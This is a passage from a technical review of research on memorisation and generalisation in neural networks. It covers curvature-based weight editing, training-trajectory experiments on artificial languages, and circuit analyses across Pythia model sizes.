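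Merullo's team estimated the average curvature of OLMo-2 7B's loss from about 20 million tokens. For each weight matrix, they recorded which input patterns tend to occur and which patterns of change at the output would affect the loss. Each combination of an input pattern and an output pattern defines a direction, and its estimated curvature is the product of the two patterns' strengths. In only three of the model's 32 layers, the team kept the highest-curvature directions that together made up 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest.

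Before the curvature edit, the model could complete nearly all of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards, it completed 3.4% of them. It also lost most of a separate set of famous quotations, completing 16.1%, compared with 60% after an earlier method that learns to suppress a given list of passages. The curvature edit therefore reduced recall of memorised text that nobody had identified in advance, although the researchers used known passages to choose which layers to edit.

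| Type of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word continuation of memorised text | 3–16% |

This pattern agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that pruning damages recall more than the use of information in the prompt. The edit barely affected recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, but reduced performance on the names of company chief executives by 78%. In one mathematics problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Such arithmetic errors might explain part of the drop in mathematics scores in other compressed models.

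The logical reasoning scores call for some caution. One test asks whether expressions such as "False or not True and False" are true or false, so a model could keep a good part of its score by guessing. The paper presents one such expression as an example of improved reasoning, but the edited model still wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true. It gets the right final answer because it no longer treats "and" as "or" in the next step. The edit also raised the average loss on ordinary text by about 0.18, so the model was worse overall even where its reasoning scores held up.

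An experiment on an image classifier separates memorisation from general ability more clearly, because the researchers knew what the classifier had memorised. They gave 10% of its training images random labels. Before the edit, the classifier gave the random label for 81.6% of those images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had learned to recognise many of the mislabelled images correctly, but the memorised labels had been overriding that ability.

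Language models may not have memorised arithmetic, even though the edit damages it. Low average curvature shows only that few inputs depend strongly on a direction, so an exact algorithm for a rare task could have the same low average curvature as stored answers. For example, if one token in 1,000 requires an addition circuit with a curvature of 50, the average is 0.05, lower than that of the memorised passage in the earlier illustration. Merullo's team recognise this and cite the helix account as a possible explanation, alongside the heuristics of Nikankin's team.

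Curvature can also be a better guide to a whole model than to individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that image diffusion models start memorising when curvature, measured with respect to changes in the image rather than the weights, begins to differ between training images and new ones. For a single image, this curvature does not indicate how many copies were in the training set.

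### When generalisation comes first

Merullo's team examined a fully trained model. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) followed small transformers as they trained on artificial languages with known rules.

In one language, any of 50 words in category M could come before any of 50 words in category N, and categories P and Q worked the same way. Each combination occurred only once in the data, and the researchers held some out. They also created artificial words whose internal representations lay on a line between the average M word and the average P word. If a model had learned only separate combinations, there would be no reason to expect its response to these artificial words to follow the categories.

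The models soon began to predict N after points near the M words and Q after points near the P words, with a gradual change between them. In the largest model, this pattern was present after 300 training steps. By the end of the 500,000-step run it had disappeared, and the model gave N little probability even at the centre of the M words, though it still predicted N much better after real M words. Apparently, it could now use what it had learned only near the words it had trained on.

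A second experiment measured generalisation and memorisation separately. Each string had six words from a vocabulary of 60. Five came from five categories in a fixed order, and a word from a sixth category could go at either end. There were ten words in each category. A model that knew nothing about the language would need

6 × log₂ 60 = 35.4 bits

to identify a string. A model that knew all the rules, but not which strings it had trained on, would need

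1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.9 bits.

The extra bit records which of two possible positions the sixth category takes. If a model needs fewer bits than this to encode its training strings, it must have learned something about those particular strings.

At first, loss on training strings and new strings moved together towards 20.9 bits. The smallest model's loss stayed near that level on both. The larger models' loss later fell below it on training strings and rose on new ones, with the biggest changes in the largest model.

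Even perfect memorisation could lower the training loss by only one bit per string, because the training set contained half of the two million grammatical strings. The largest model still lost much of its ability to predict new strings as it memorised the training strings. It trained for 128 passes over the data without weight decay, so it had plenty of opportunity to memorise.

This is the reverse of the order in grokking, and it means a smaller network or a shorter run would have generalised better in these experiments. Wang and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Morris's team, but the two are compatible because Morris's team compared datasets of different sizes rather than stages of a single run. Experiments on artificial languages with such simple categories can show that generalisation sometimes comes first, but not how often it does in ordinary text.

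### The same circuit at different sizes

If a smaller or less-trained model can still do a task, researchers can check whether it uses the same method as a stronger one. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this by tracing circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout a training run of 300 billion tokens. They also tested the performance of some larger Pythia models.

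The researchers chose four simple tasks. In the one they studied most closely, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", because John is the giver. The circuit for this task has three main steps.

1. Some attention heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has already occurred.
2. Other heads use this information to direct later heads away from "John".
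3. The final heads copy "Mary" to the output, while others lower the probability of the repeated name.

This procedure works on names in general, so it isn't a table of memorized sentences. The smallest Pythia model never learned the task. Those with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it and used broadly the same three steps, although the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the others used to detect repeated names. Across the four tasks, larger models tended to have circuits with more components, so a larger circuit doesn't necessarily mean a different method.

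The algorithm was also stable during training, although the heads that carried it out changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped after about 30 billion, but other heads took over and performance hardly changed. At the checkpoints the researchers tested after the circuit had formed, the heads responsible for the final step explained more than 70% of the relevant effect. An experimenter who compared only individual heads might have wrongly concluded that the model had switched to a different algorithm.

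In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after the first 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the full run. The heads that copy names emerged between 2 billion and 8 billion tokens, at about the same time as the ability to do the task. A Pythia model stopped at 1 billion tokens would therefore fail at this task, even though the fully trained model solves it with a general procedure. This is a counterexample, in ordinary language models, to the claim that such a failure reveals memorisation. Like other comparisons of checkpoints, this one doesn't separate the effect of less text from the effect of fewer training steps.

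The evidence is weaker for abilities that only large models have, because Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could learn. They warn that harder tasks may allow a wider variety of algorithms. They also defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance. Two models could therefore share a circuit but differ in their other connections, which might matter most on unusual inputs.

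Nikankin's team studied a harder ability, arithmetic, in Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint they found with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. At step 23,000, after about 48 billion training tokens (roughly a sixth of the total), the model already relied on heuristics, and switching off 25 relevant units per layer reduced its accuracy almost to zero. At the intermediate checkpoints, an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution came from units that the final model also used as heuristics. The team found no sign that the model had used a different method first.

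The researchers could not examine how the model did sums before it was good at them, the stage that matters most for explaining a collapse. The circuit found later in training doesn't show whether an earlier checkpoint failed because it had only a few heuristics, because its heuristics were imprecise, or because it had memorised some common sums.

A more direct test would be to train models of the same size on samples of text, each contained in the next, of for example 3 billion, 30 billion and 300 billion tokens. The smaller samples would be repeated so that all three models trained for the same number of steps. Researchers would then trace how each model adds, including on sums it gets wrong. None of the circuit studies described here made this comparison. If the 30-billion-token model placed numbers on the same circles but less precisely, its lower score would reflect a noisier version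 of the same method. If it succeeded only on sums that occurred in its text, and patching revealed no shared representation of the answer, it would be relying on stored sums. Even then, the model trained on 300 billion tokens could be using an algorithm.
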